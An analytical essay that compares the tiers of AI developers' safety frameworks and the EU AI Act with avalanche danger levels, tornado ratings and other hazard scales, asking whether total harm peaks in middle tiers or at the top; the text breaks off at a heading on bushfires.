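# Do the Middle Tiers of AI Risk Frameworks Concentrate Harm?

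## What danger scales and AI risk tiers rate, and which tier is the middle

Avalanche services, AI developers and lawmakers all sort dangerous things into ordered steps, or tiers, and attach advice or duties to each. On the avalanche danger scale, a tier is a rating for one region on one day and comes with advice for skiers. In an AI developer's safety framework, a tier is a rating for a model. It determines which safeguards (measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour of an AI system) the developer must have in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further. The lowest tier often carries no special duty.

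The European avalanche scale has five danger levels: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high (North American services call the last one extreme). About half of avalanche deaths occur at level 3, considerable, according to *Danger levels*, the guide to the scale from SLF, Switzerland's institute for snow and avalanche research. If AI tiers followed the same pattern, systems in the middle would do more total harm than those at the top, and a regulator who watched only the top would miss most of the harm. Harm from AI may be concentrated in the middle tiers, or at the top, where one event could outweigh everything below. The avalanche pattern may also come largely from the way people count deaths. No published study seems to have tested the claim directly for AI systems, so the case for AI is an inference from other hazards.

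### Hazard, exposure and risk

Most of the argument depends on SLF's distinction between danger and risk. SLF gives the example of an avalanche that releases on a glacier during a snowstorm. There is danger, but if nobody is in the area there is no risk. The same avalanche on a popular touring route on a sunny weekend brings a much greater risk, yet the bulletin may give the same danger level for both days. SLF's "danger" is more generally called hazard, the potential to cause harm whether or not anyone is in its way. Exposure is how many people, or how much use, the hazard can reach. Risk is the probability that damage will occur, and it requires both hazard and exposure.

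SLF's forecasters deliberately leave exposure out, so they assess a fine weekend the same way as a stormy weekday, and a populated valley the same way as remote terrain. They rate how easily the snowpack releases, how many places are prone to release, and how large the avalanches are likely to be. These factors can offset one another. Small fresh snowdrifts that a single skier can easily set off often get only level 2, because the slides are unlikely to bury anyone. A weak layer deep in old snow can get level 3 even where trigger points are fairly rare, because the avalanches are often large. SLF expects more deaths in such old snow than with other avalanche problems at the same danger level, so two days with the same number need not be equally deadly. Level 4 also covers both "road high" days, when very large natural avalanches can reach transport routes, and "skier high" days, when roads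 are mostly unaffected and the people in acute danger are those who have left the marked pistes.

For AI, hazard is what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, and exposure is the number of users, tasks or connected computers it can reach. As with avalanches, exposure can also set off the hazard. SLF reports that in more than 90% of cases where a slab avalanche buried a snow sports enthusiast, that person or someone in the same group had triggered it. Similarly, a model does nothing until somebody runs it. The comparison is weaker on who gets hurt, because a ski tourer mostly endangers the touring party, whereas misuse of a model can hurt people who have never used it.

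### The harm in a tier

The total harm in a tier is the product of four terms:

**harm in a tier = time (or number of systems) in the tier × exposure × chance of an incident per exposure × harm per incident**

For avalanches, time is the number of days at a danger level, and exposure is the number of skiers out on an average day at that level. Risk per exposure (the chance of an incident per exposure) is the chance of an accident per skier-day. Harm per incident is the number of deaths per accident. For AI, the number of systems replaces the number of days, and exposure might be the number of tasks people give an average system. Risk per exposure is then the chance of a harmful incident per task.

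The number of days, multiplied by skier-days per day, accidents per skier-day and deaths per accident, equals the number of deaths by definition. People often lack one of these numbers, usually exposure, because accident reports do not cover tours on which nothing happened. The amount of activity without incident is the base rate. Without it, nobody can tell from a count of accidents at level 3 whether a tour at level 3 is more dangerous than one at level 2.

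Comparing two neighbouring tiers gives a condition. Write t for time, e for exposure, r for risk per exposure and h for harm per incident, with 1 for the lower tier and 2 for the higher one. Total harm rises from the lower tier to the higher only if

**(r₂ × h₂) / (r₁ × h₁) > (t₁ × e₁) / (t₂ × e₂)**

In words, risk per exposure and harm per incident must together grow by a larger factor than time and exposure together shrink.

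SLF's forecasting frequencies give an idea of how high that hurdle can be. In the Alps level 3 applies on around one day in three, and level 4 on 2.1% of winter days, so time shrinks by a factor of about fifteen. Suppose as many people went touring on an average level 4 day as on an average level 3 day. A tour would then have to be about fifteen times as deadly at level 4 before that level overtook level 3 in total deaths. If half of those people stayed at home, it would have to be thirty times as deadly. Between level 2 and level 3 there is hardly any hurdle. Level 2 applies on two days in five, so with equal exposure a tour at level 3 need only be about 1.2 times as deadly for level 3 to draw ahead. (SLF also gives rounder figures, 50% of the winter for level 2 and 30% for level 3, which put the factor nearer 1.7.)

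Harm therefore peaks in the middle only if the condition holds on every step up to the middle tier and fails beyond it. The same arithmetic can put the peak at any tier. If the worst incidents of some hazard were thousands of times as bad as its ordinary ones, a fifteenfold threshold would hardly matter, and the harm would be concentrated in the top tier. A peak in the middle also doesn't mean that the middle tier is the most dangerous. A tour at level 4 can be far deadlier than a tour at level 3, yet level 4 can have fewer deaths in total because there are so few level 4 days.

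### How developers divide the scale

AI developers mostly classify their models by capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards. Thresholds are the boundaries between tiers, so one threshold makes two tiers and two thresholds make three. A middle tier is any tier with at least one tier above it and one below it, whatever its label, so a scheme with a single threshold has no middle tier.

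OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability opens a new kind of route that has no ready precedent. What this amounts to differs by category:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.
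- In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.
- In AI self-improvement, a High model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model can fully automate AI research.

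OpenAI's duties increase with each threshold. It must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and in the 2025 text the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

High is therefore the middle tier of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with Critical above it and everything that falls short of High below. Earlier versions also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its operations. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the middle tier concerns harm on that scale, and OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means. The tiers do not rate ordinary fraud or bad medical advice, so counting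 those harms by tier would not be meaningful.

A model also gets a separate rating in each category. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none of them reaches High in self-improvement. Each model is therefore in the middle tier for two categories and the bottom tier for one. High, though the middle tier, was the highest any model had reached until September 2026, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, the top tier, in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

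OpenAI has begun to rework its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it committed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to bring its training and deployment safeguards together in that framework. The following month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and a framework being prepared to codify them. The Critical threshold OpenAI applied to Astra was still substantially the same as in 2025.

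Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are schemes of the same kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives Anthropic's policy as an example of a scheme that maps specific model capabilities to specific safety measures. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Extra measures apply at a critical level, but it need not be the highest level, as "critical" is at OpenAI. In schemes like these, the middle tier has to be identified separately for each danger. A danger with only one threshold has no middle tier, and if there are two, the middle tier is the band between them. Anthropic also has to keep its policy consistent with a second document. The AI news site TensorFeed reports that in December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, California's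 frontier AI law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

### How the European Union divides it

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) count three levels in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk, with a few exceptions. It allows high-risk systems on the market if they meet mandatory requirements, including a risk management system that reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Everything else is minimal risk, for which the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. A system can count as high-risk because EU product safety rules already cover the product, or because its use is on a list of critical areas, such as helping judicial authorities interpret the law. A change of purpose can move a system to another level. For example, the Act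 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes, and Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act as classifying the same technology as high-risk when it is used for those purposes.

The European Commission also speaks of "limited risk", which would make a fourth level between minimal and high. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level, although they also write of mandatory requirements for systems with "high or limited risk". High risk is the only middle tier unless limited risk is counted as a second one. The duties at the limited-risk level are mostly about transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, so counting it would move a great many everyday chatbots from the bottom tier to a middle tier with no change in what they do. Anyone who wants to count harm by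 tier under the Act therefore has to decide first whether limited risk is a separate tier, and that choice could determine the result.

The Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models. According to Koessler and colleagues, it classifies such a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it places stricter duties on the provider. General-purpose models are therefore divided into two tiers, with no middle tier.

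The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how providers can meet those duties, introduces finer tiers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers* that the draft Code explicitly called for risk tiering. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up an example framework mainly from the Code's safety and security chapter. It has headings for deciding which risks to accept and for estimating how soon models will reach "higher tiers". It leaves placeholders for developers to fill in, so in practice the middle tier depends on the document each developer writes.

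OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026, has a section on risk tiers that covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes the document as an account of how the company's practices fit the Code and Californian law, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. The two frameworks do not have tiers for the same dangers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, but the 2026 document includes harmful manipulation in its tiers.

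### Which tier is the middle

| Scheme | Tiers, lowest to highest | Middle tier | Main basis for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| European avalanche danger scale | low, moderate, considerable, high, very high | considerable at the centre, with moderate and high on either side | snowpack stability, number of prone places, avalanche size |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | below High, High, Critical | High | capability, in each of three categories |
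| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | the bands between its thresholds | the band between two thresholds; none where there is only one | capability |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | the bands between its critical capability levels | the band between two levels; none where there is only one | capability |
| EU AI Act, read as three levels | minimal, high, unacceptable | high | purpose and area of use |
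| EU AI Act, read as four levels | minimal, limited, high, unacceptable | limited and high | purpose and area of use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | without systemic risk, with systemic risk | none | computation used in training |
| EU Code of Practice | each developer's own | depends on the developer | each developer's own |

The middle tier is called "high" in OpenAI's scheme, and also in the Act if the Act is read as having three levels. On the avalanche scale, "high" is the fourth of five levels, and the middle level is "considerable". A reader who sees an AI model rated High could easily take that for the top rating.

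The claim that "most harm falls in the middle" is stronger for a three-tier AI scheme, which has only one middle tier, than for a longer scale. Three of the five avalanche levels are middle tiers, since each has a level above and a level below, and it would be surprising if most deaths did not occur at those three levels. The more interesting fact is that about half occur at the central level alone.

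All these schemes also divide a more or less continuous quantity into steps. SLF notes that the danger in the mountains changes continuously, and from level 2 upwards its forecasters mark whether dry-snow danger lies towards the bottom, middle or top of the level. The level is also a forecast for a whole region, which skiers should check on the spot. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do. Both schemes leave room for misplacement, which means putting a day or a system in a tier other than the one its true hazard warrants.

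### Tiers of capability and tiers of expected harm

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between thresholds based on training compute, capability, and risk. Training compute is easy to measure early on, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself, and older industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not be more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The range between those two figures is also a middle tier, bounded by levels of risk.

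Caputo and colleagues want AI tiers to be defined by expected harm, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. They sketch four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In their illustration, a minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm at 1% but not 5%. They argue against relying on capability tests alone because a model's abilities can be uneven, so a test can miss the dangerous one, and because tests don't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. But placing a system by expected harm also requires estimating what attackers can do and what the model will encounter in use. Caputo and colleagues concede that for some dangers the error bars are unacceptably large. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability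 thresholds for decisions. That seems sensible, given how little anyone can yet say about the probability of an AI disaster.

The EU AI Act's levels fit neither description. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it does not set the boundaries between its categories in those terms. Gasiola and colleagues add that the EU has presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines.

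How a middle tier could collect the most harm depends on what the tiers rate. Danger levels and capability tiers leave out exposure, so low exposure at the top can bring the total harm there below the total in the middle, as in the avalanche arithmetic. Tiers of expected harm already include exposure, so a system that few people can reach has a lower expected harm and may land in a lower tier. The total for each tier is then the number of systems times the expected harm of each, and the middle can have the largest total only if it contains more systems than the top. Forty middle-tier systems with an expected loss of $1 million each would outweigh two top-tier systems with an expected loss of $15 million each.

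Safeguards complicate the comparison further. OpenAI tests for its thresholds on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The tier therefore describes a model without the refusals that the public version has. Caputo and colleagues, by contrast, allow safeguards to move a system into a lower tier. Under OpenAI's method, a well-guarded High model stays High even if its risk per exposure is lower than that of a weaker, unguarded model. A count of AI incidents by capability tier would therefore reflect both the developers' safeguards and the hazard of their models, and it could not separate the two without further evidence.

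## The case that middle tiers collect the most harm

Avalanche forecasters make the best-known version of this argument. At level 1, avalanches are hard to trigger and usually small. At levels 4 and 5 the danger is obvious, but those days are rare and many people stay on the pistes. Level 3 is common, and the mountains still look inviting even though the danger is high enough to kill people. SLF describes level 3 as the most critical situation for backcountry tourers, although levels 4 and 5 are more dangerous.

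The danger is also harder for skiers to see in the middle of the scale. According to the *Avalanche Danger Scale*, a guide from the association of European avalanche warning services (EAWS), alarm signs such as fresh avalanches and cracks shooting through the snow are common near the top of level 3. They are missing near the bottom of the level, where people often choose riskier terrain without realising it.

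### Deaths by danger level

SLF publishes each level's share of winter days and its share of avalanche deaths. Dividing the share of deaths by the share of days gives a rough measure of how deadly an average day at that level is. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Danger level | Share of winter | Share of deaths | Deaths relative to days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
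| 2, moderate | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| 3, considerable | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 4, high | about 2% | 10% | 4.8 |
| 5, very high | very rare | 1% | too few days to say |

(The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The last column uses SLF's more exact 2.1% for level 4.)

An average day at level 4 is nearly three times as deadly as one at level 3, which is nearly three times as deadly as one at level 2, but total deaths peak at level 3. With SLF's other frequencies (two days in five for level 2, one in three for level 3), the three levels keep the same order of deaths per day, though level 3 is only twice as deadly as level 2, and level 4 a little over three times as deadly as level 3. The figure for level 5 deserves little weight because it rests on so few deaths. Switzerland has averaged 24 avalanche deaths a year since 1936/37, according to SLF's *Long-term statistics*,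 and 1% of that is about one death every four years.

Other Swiss counts also peak at level 3. *Avalanche incidents in Switzerland in relation to the predicted danger degree* (Harvey, 2002) covers twelve winters up to 1998/99, with 45% of fatal accidents at level 3 and 30% at level 2. *Lawinenunfälle Schweizer Alpen* (Schweizer and Techel, 2017) covers the twenty winters up to 2015/16, with about 60% at level 3, 32% at level 2, 2% at level 1 and 5% at levels 4 and 5 together.

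It is less certain how much deadlier a level 4 day is than a level 3 day. Combining Schweizer and Techel's figures with SLF's frequencies gives only about a fifth more fatal accidents on an average day at level 4 or 5 than on one at level 3. But Schweizer and Techel count fatal accidents rather than deaths, so an accident that kills five people counts once.

These ratios don't measure the risk to an individual skier. Harvey calculated a similar index by dividing the number of people caught in avalanches at each level by how often that level applied. The index rose exponentially up the scale, but he warned against reading it as individual risk because he didn't know how many people had been out.

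### Risk per stretch of ski tour

Nearly twenty years later, GPS recordings supplied much of the missing base rate. *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken* (Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2021) combined Swiss accident records with tracks from 7,355 ski and snowboard tours from the winters of 2005/06 to 2018/19. People had uploaded most of the tracks to mountaineering websites, along with reports on conditions.

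The researchers resampled each track to one point every ten metres and removed points outside potential avalanche terrain, such as those in dense forest or on flat ground far from any steep slope. Filtering the accidents in the same way left 2.1 million points and 784 accidents, and they looked up the forecast danger level for each. Dividing the number of accidents by the number of points at each level gives a measure of risk per exposure. The method can't give the absolute chance of an accident, because the tracks are only a small sample of all Swiss touring. It can compare danger levels, provided that people record about the same share of tours at every level.

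| Danger level | Accidents | GPS points in avalanche terrain | Risk relative to level 1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 29 | 532,022 | 1 | |
| 2, moderate | 353 | 1,183,560 | 5.5 | 3.7 to 8.0 |
| 3, considerable | 401 | 421,033 | 17.5 | 12.0 to 25.4 |
| 4, high | 1 | 1,056 | 17.4 | 2.4 to 127.3 |

Level 3 has a fifth of the points and half of the accidents. The distance people covered in avalanche terrain fell by a factor of 2.8 between level 2 and level 3, while the risk per point rose by a factor of 3.2. Risk therefore rose by slightly more than exposure fell, which is the condition for total harm to rise from one tier to the next. In 1997, the avalanche expert Werner Munter assumed that the danger doubles from one level to the next. If he had been right, level 3 would have had about 250 accidents, and level 2 would have had the most.

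Level 3's lead is larger for serious accidents, in which someone died, was injured or was completely buried in snow. Winkler and colleagues found that the risk of a serious accident was 3.7 times as high at level 3 as at level 2. This is probably the better comparison, because Swiss records of serious accidents are much more complete than those of minor ones.

The weak point in the risk estimates is the assumption that people upload tracks equally often at every danger level, which Winkler and colleagues could not check. If tourers were less likely to upload tours made on level 3 days, the estimated risk at level 3 would be too high. The peak at level 3 is in the accident counts, which this bias would not affect.

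The level 4 estimate of 17.4 is based on a single accident, so its interval runs from less than half the risk at level 2 to about seven times the risk at level 3. The risk appears to stop rising after level 3, but Winkler and colleagues say they have too few data to support that conclusion.

### Why level 4 has a tenth of all deaths

One accident in 784 is about 0.1%, yet SLF attributes 10% of avalanche deaths to level 4. The figures differ mainly because they cover different people. Winkler and colleagues counted only ski and snowboard tours, on which people climb mostly under their own power. They left out snowshoe tours and off-piste riding, in which people take a lift up and leave the marked runs on the way down.

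Off-piste riders are much less inclined than tourers to stay away at level 4. In *Avalanche risk for recreationists in backcountry and in off-piste area*, Zweifel, Raez and Stucki (2006) used light barriers and ski patrollers to count riders on three off-piste runs around Davos in the winter of 2005/06, and boards at two car parks where tourers could sign in. Only 3.2% of the touring took place at level 4, against 18.5% of the off-piste riding. The touring figure is less reliable, because only about one tourer in five signed the board and the researchers had to scale up the numbers. But the gap is large, and Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach (2022), in *Lawinenrisiko auf Skitouren*, also report that hardly anyone tours at level 4, so hardly any touring accidents happen at that level, unlike in freeriding (another name for off-piste riding).

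Level 4 avalanches can also reach people who are not skiing. Of the 248 deaths in the twelve winters Harvey studied, 33 did not occur during recreation. The median length of avalanches that did damage was 375 metres at level 3 and 1,370 metres at level 4, long enough in many cases to reach a road or a building. Property damage occurred almost entirely at levels 3 to 5.

Techel and Zweifel (2013), in *Recreational avalanche accidents in Switzerland*, report that deaths in buildings, on roads and in similar places fell from 8.2 a year in the 1940s and 1950s to 1.5 a year in the two decades up to 2011/12. That is still about 7% of recent Swiss avalanche deaths. If many of them happened at level 4, they would account for a good part of that level's 10%.

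### What if skiers did not stay away?

Level 4 could have few accidents because it is rare or because people avoid it. The difference matters for other hazards, where only one of these may be true of the most dangerous tier.

Winkler and colleagues' data include more than 4,200 kilometres of avalanche terrain at level 3 and less than 11 kilometres at level 4, a ratio of about 400 to 1. By SLF's frequencies, level 3 is about fourteen times as common as level 4. The remaining factor of about 28 is left to people staying at home, making shorter tours or keeping out of avalanche terrain at level 4.

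Suppose that people had toured as much on an average level 4 day as on an average level 3 day. If the risk per point had been the same as at level 3, the expected number of accidents at level 4 would have been

**401 × 2.1 / 30 ≈ 28**

The risk at level 4 was probably higher than that. The risk rose about fourfold per level from level 1 to level 3, and another such rise would give 112 accidents. The top of the confidence interval would give about 200. Winkler and colleagues also cite an expert estimate that the risk rises tenfold per level, which would give about 280. All three figures are well below 401.

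The calculation is rough. It applies SLF's general frequencies to these fourteen winters, and it assumes that the extra tourers would have chosen similar terrain and been about as skilful as those who went out at level 3. It also assumes that an accident at level 4 does about as much harm as one at level 3, which Harvey's measurements support. Although a skier is more likely to set off an avalanche at level 4, the avalanches that caught skiers and other recreationists were much the same size at every level from 1 to 4, typically 200 to 250 metres long, about 60 metres wide and around 50 centimetres deep at the fracture.

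Rarity alone would therefore keep ski tourers' accidents at level 4 below those at level 3, even if nobody heeded the warning. Avoidance alone would also be enough. If level 4 had been as common as level 3 and tourers had avoided it as much as they did, there would have been about fourteen accidents at level 4 instead of one. Avoidance is the larger of the two factors for this group.

Across all avalanche deaths, however, the Swiss peak at level 3 is due more to the rarity of level 4 days than to people avoiding them. If level 4 days were as common as level 3 days and people behaved as they do now, level 4 would have nearly three times as many deaths as level 3. Tourers avoid level 4 days, but this doesn't offset the deaths among off-piste riders who still go out and people on roads and in buildings.

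### Good snow and danger come together

The forecasters' argument also depends on people continuing to go out in the middle tier. If they stayed at home at level 3 as they do at level 4, deaths would peak at level 2. They go out partly because the snowfall that makes slopes dangerous also makes them enjoyable to ski. Zweifel and colleagues sorted snow conditions around Davos into good, medium and poor, and found that good snow was more common at higher danger levels. Off-piste riders responded strongly to good snow, while tourers were more active in medium and poor snow.

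Zweifel later published a longer study with Philippe Wäger, based on three winters of counts. Kurzeder (2010) summarises it for a freeriding website in *More and more freeriders, more and more risk*. He writes that only half as many ski tourers were out at level 3 as at level 2, but more freeriders were. The figure for tourers roughly matches the GPS data, in which the distance covered per day in avalanche terrain fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, depending on which of SLF's frequencies one uses. Kurzeder gives no number for the freeriders, and the counts come from one small resort and nearby touring areas, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

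The accident records fit this account. Schweizer and Techel found that 74% of fatal off-piste accidents happened at level 3. Fatal touring accidents were more evenly divided, with 54% at level 3 and 42% at level 2. In Techel and Zweifel's data, which include non-fatal accidents, 73% of off-piste accidents happened at level 3, while touring accidents split equally between levels 2 and 3. For tourers, lower exposure at level 3 cancels most of the extra risk. For off-piste riders, exposure appears to increase along with the risk, so harm rises steeply from level 2 to level 3.

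Exactly where the peak falls therefore depends on who is exposed. In Harvey's older data, most of the people caught on ski tours were caught at level 2, and most of those caught off-piste at level 3. Both are middle tiers, so the general claim survives, but the neat result that half of all deaths fall at the central level comes from mixing groups that behave differently. (It also depends on where forecasters draw the boundaries between levels.)

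Tourers who go out at level 3 change their plans little. Winkler and colleagues measured the steepest part of each tour and found a median of 41° at level 1, 39° at level 2 and 37° at level 3. A slope of 37° is still steep enough for a typical avalanche accident. Tourers also stayed lower at level 3, with a median height of about 2,000 metres in avalanche terrain, compared with 2,230 metres at level 1. In their 2022 article, Winkler, Techel and Schmudlach conclude that these adjustments fall far short of offsetting the rise in danger, and that tourers on average accept much more risk as the danger level rises.

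They think this can be reasonable. They point out that to keep the risk equal at every level, people would have to give up nearly all touring at level 2 or ski far more steep slopes at level 1. Someone who values touring will sensibly take more risk on some days than on others. So harm can peak at the middle levels even when everyone understands the scale, and such a peak isn't by itself evidence that the warnings have failed.

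Experienced people, such as mountain guides, have these accidents too. Harvey found that most of theirs happened at level 2, which he describes as very difficult to judge in the terrain. Avalanches killed 149 people in Europe in the winter of 2025/26, 18 of them in Switzerland. PlanetSKI's *European Avalanche Death Toll Reaches 149 After One of the Worst Winters* (2026) reports that the victims of that winter's avalanches included a notable number of guides, ski patrollers and instructors, and that even experts found the danger hard to recognise. The report gives the danger level for only two deaths, both at level 2 in France in May, so it doesn't show how that winter's deaths were distributed across danger levels.

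### Temperature and volcanoes

Deaths from heat and cold follow a similar pattern, although people can't entirely avoid the weather by staying at home. *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature* (Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 74 million deaths in 13 countries and attributed 7.7% of them to temperatures above or below the local optimum. Extreme temperatures, meaning those on the coldest 2.5% and hottest 2.5% of days in each place, accounted for only 0.86% of all deaths. So nearly nine in ten of the temperature-related deaths came from moderate heat and, above all, moderate cold.

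Extreme days made up 5% of days but had 11% of the temperature-related deaths, so an extreme day was still more than twice as deadly as the average of the other days. Level 4 on the avalanche scale is similar, with 2% of days and 10% of deaths. Both categories have a small share of the deaths almost entirely because such days are rare. "Moderate" temperatures cover 95% of the year, so a large share of the deaths was bound to occur then, which makes the comparison less impressive than it first appears.

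The eruption of Whakaari/White Island in New Zealand is closer to the off-piste case, because people had paid to be near the hazard. New Zealand's volcanic alert scale runs from 0 to 5. GeoNet, the country's geological monitoring service, raised Whakaari from level 1 to level 2, "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest", on 18 November 2019. Tours to the crater continued. On 9 December the volcano erupted while 47 people were on the island, and 22 of them died.

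Level 2 is a middle tier, the highest level short of an eruption. Levels 3 to 5 describe eruptions already under way, when tour boats would have little reason to land. The island was most dangerous to visitors at a level when visits were still allowed, and they had come to see an active crater. One disaster can't show that most volcanic deaths happen at middle alert levels, though, and large eruptions elsewhere have killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Whakaari is an example of how people can remain exposed in a middle tier after a public warning.

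### The prediction for AI

Applied to AI, the view predicts that systems between two capability thresholds, such as those OpenAI rates High but not Critical, will do more total harm than systems below or above that range. Systems above the upper threshold should still do the most harm per task. The prediction covers only the kinds of harm that a framework rates.

The prediction holds only if use falls from the middle tier to the top by a larger factor than harm per task rises. Use could fall that much because there are few top-tier models, developers restrict access to them, or customers prefer cheaper ones. From the bottom tier to the middle, use should fall only a little or even grow, because greater capability probably attracts users at least as strongly as powder snow attracts skiers. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is useful to people who repair them and to people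 who exploit them, so the ability that puts it in a higher tier is also a reason to use it.

Usage and incident records could contradict these claims. If the most capable models were also the most heavily used, AI would lack the rare top tier on which the avalanche result depends. The prediction would also fail if all models were used equally and there were as many at the top as in the middle.

Models in the top tier may also not stay rare. Avalanche danger seldom reaches level 4 because storms pass and the snowpack settles, but a model doesn't become less capable after a few days, and developers keep releasing stronger ones. If the thresholds stay where they are, more and more models will cross the highest one. Harm might then peak in the middle tiers only during the years when most models are in them.

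The avalanche case also depends on accidents being about equally bad at every level. This is nearly true for skiers, since most fatal avalanches kill one person and the avalanches that catch skiers are of similar size across the scale. But AI developers define their higher tiers partly by more severe possible harm, and a large enough increase in severity would outweigh even a four-hundredfold difference in exposure.

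## The case that the highest tier holds most of the harm

AI safety frameworks such as OpenAI's focus on catastrophic harm. The usual argument for this is that severity can grow faster than frequency falls from one tier to the next, so a few events in the top tier can cause more harm than all the events in lower tiers combined.

Suppose that AI systems in a middle tier cause 1,000 incidents a year, each of which kills one person. Top-tier systems cause no deaths in most years, but every year there is a 1% chance of an event that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability of an event multiplied by its death toll:

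**middle tier: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 deaths a year**

**top tier: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year**

The top tier has ten times the expected harm of the middle tier, although it causes no deaths in 99 years out of 100. Over twenty years, the middle tier would cause 20,000 deaths, and there is an 82% chance that the top tier would cause none. The two tiers would have equal expected harm if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were 0.1%.

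The same arithmetic works on a longer scale. If events become ten times as deadly at each step up but only five times as rare, total deaths double with each step. For example, 1,000 events that kill one person each cause 1,000 deaths, 200 that kill ten each cause 2,000, and 40 that kill a hundred each cause 4,000. If events became twenty times as rare at each step, the total would halve instead. Statisticians call death tolls heavy-tailed when very large ones, though rare, are far more common than a bell curve would predict. If the tail is heavy enough, the few largest events cause most of the deaths.

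### Tornadoes

Tornado deaths in the United States are concentrated near the top of the rating scale. Ashley (2007), in *Spatial and Temporal Analysis of Tornado Fatalities in the United States*, counted 18,717 deaths between 1880 and 2005. Tornadoes with the top two of the six ratings, F4 and F5, caused 66.3% of those deaths. From 1950 to 2004, a period with official counts of all tornadoes, F4 and F5 tornadoes made up 2.1% of the total and caused 67.5% of the deaths. On average, each killed nearly a hundred times as many people as a lower-rated tornado.

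The lead has since narrowed. In *Tornado Fatalities* (2019), Alexandra Anderson-Frey and Harold Brooks analysed 16,232 tornadoes from 2003 to 2017, most of them rated on the newer Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale. A summary by Anderson-Frey, published in Satterfield's *Things We Know About Deadly Tornadoes* (2019), gives the shares for the lowest and highest ratings. The middle row below is the remainder.

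| Rating | Share of tornadoes | Share of deadly tornadoes | Share of deaths | Deaths relative to tornadoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF0 and EF1 | 86% | 11.9% | 3.9% | 0.05 |
| EF2 and EF3 | 13.2% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |
| EF4 and EF5 | 0.8% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 64 |

EF2 and EF3 tornadoes were about 16.5 times as common as EF4 and EF5 tornadoes, but the stronger ones killed about 18.5 times as many people each, on average, and so caused slightly more deaths in total. Nearly two-thirds of deadly tornadoes were EF2 or EF3. EF4 and EF5 tornadoes lead in deaths because the worst of them kill so many people. A deadly EF5 tornado kills 29 people on average, while a deadly EF0 tornado usually kills one.

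These figures combine the top two ratings. Since EF4 is strictly a middle tier, they are evidence that harm is concentrated near the top of the scale, but not necessarily in the highest tier alone.

Surveyors also rate a tornado only after it has passed, so nobody can use the rating to stay out of its way. Weather Underground's *An historical look at F5 EF5 tornadoes* explains that, under both scales, surveyors assess the damage first and infer the wind speed from it. The rating therefore depends partly on what the tornado hits, and a violent tornado that crosses empty fields may leave little damage to rate. This probably makes violent tornadoes look rarer, and each one deadlier, than they really are. It should affect their share of deaths much less, because a tornado that kills many people has usually destroyed buildings too. A proper comparison with avalanche levels would count deaths by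 the danger that forecasters had announced beforehand.

### Bushfires

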